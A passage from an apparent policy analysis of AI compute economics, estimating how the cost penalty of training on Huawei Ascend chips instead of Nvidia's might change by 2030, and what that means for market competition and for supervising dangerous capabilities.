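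Folding improves speed more than cost. Each chip contains twice as much silicon, and the extra bonding step can ruin both dies. Folding would lower the penalty mainly by saving electricity and reducing the number of chips, links and servers in a cluster. Nvidia also expects to stack logic in Feynman in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process, so folding alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### A larger penalty and a smaller bill

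The cost penalty can rise while avoiding a mandate gets cheaper in dollars, because the penalty is measured relative to Nvidia's chips at a given time, and both Ascends and Nvidia's chips improve. Better algorithms also reduce the training needed to reach any given capability.

Take the central estimate for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $750 million on Ascends today at a penalty of 2.9. Suppose that Nvidia's performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year and that algorithms keep cutting the necessary computation by a factor of 2.8 a year. After four years, the results for different rates of Ascend progress are:

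| Ascend gain in performance per dollar | Penalty in 2030 | Cost of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Ascends | Cost of today's capability on Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | $750 million | $12 million |
| 20% a year | 6.9 | $360 million | $6 million |
| 49% a year | 2.9 | $150 million | $2.5 million |
| 70% a year | 1.7 | $90 million | $1.5 million |

In the first row, Huawei makes no progress and the penalty grows almost fivefold, but the capability still costs a sixtieth of what it does now. Algorithms may improve more slowly. At the slow end of the published range, where the computation needed halves every 14 months, the cost would be about $70 million instead of $12 million, still less than a tenth of today's cost.

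For a company racing to have the best model, the relative penalty matters more. Better algorithms also help its rivals, so it has to keep spending large sums, and a sevenfold penalty would leave it with a seventh of the computation for the same money. Huang's warning about a protected market concerns this kind of competition. On present roadmaps, the demand created by a mandate looks too small to end Nvidia's lead.

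The absolute cost matters more if the purpose of a mandate is to keep a particular dangerous capability under supervision. A group that wants a model that can help design a weapon doesn't need the best model in the world. If its budget for the training run is $10 million, it would have to wait for the cost on Ascends to fall to that level from $750 million. That would take about three years if Ascends improve as fast as Nvidia's chips, and a little over four if they don't improve at all. The group would have to wait about 2.3 years even with Nvidia's best chips, so relying on Ascends adds between nine months and just under two years.
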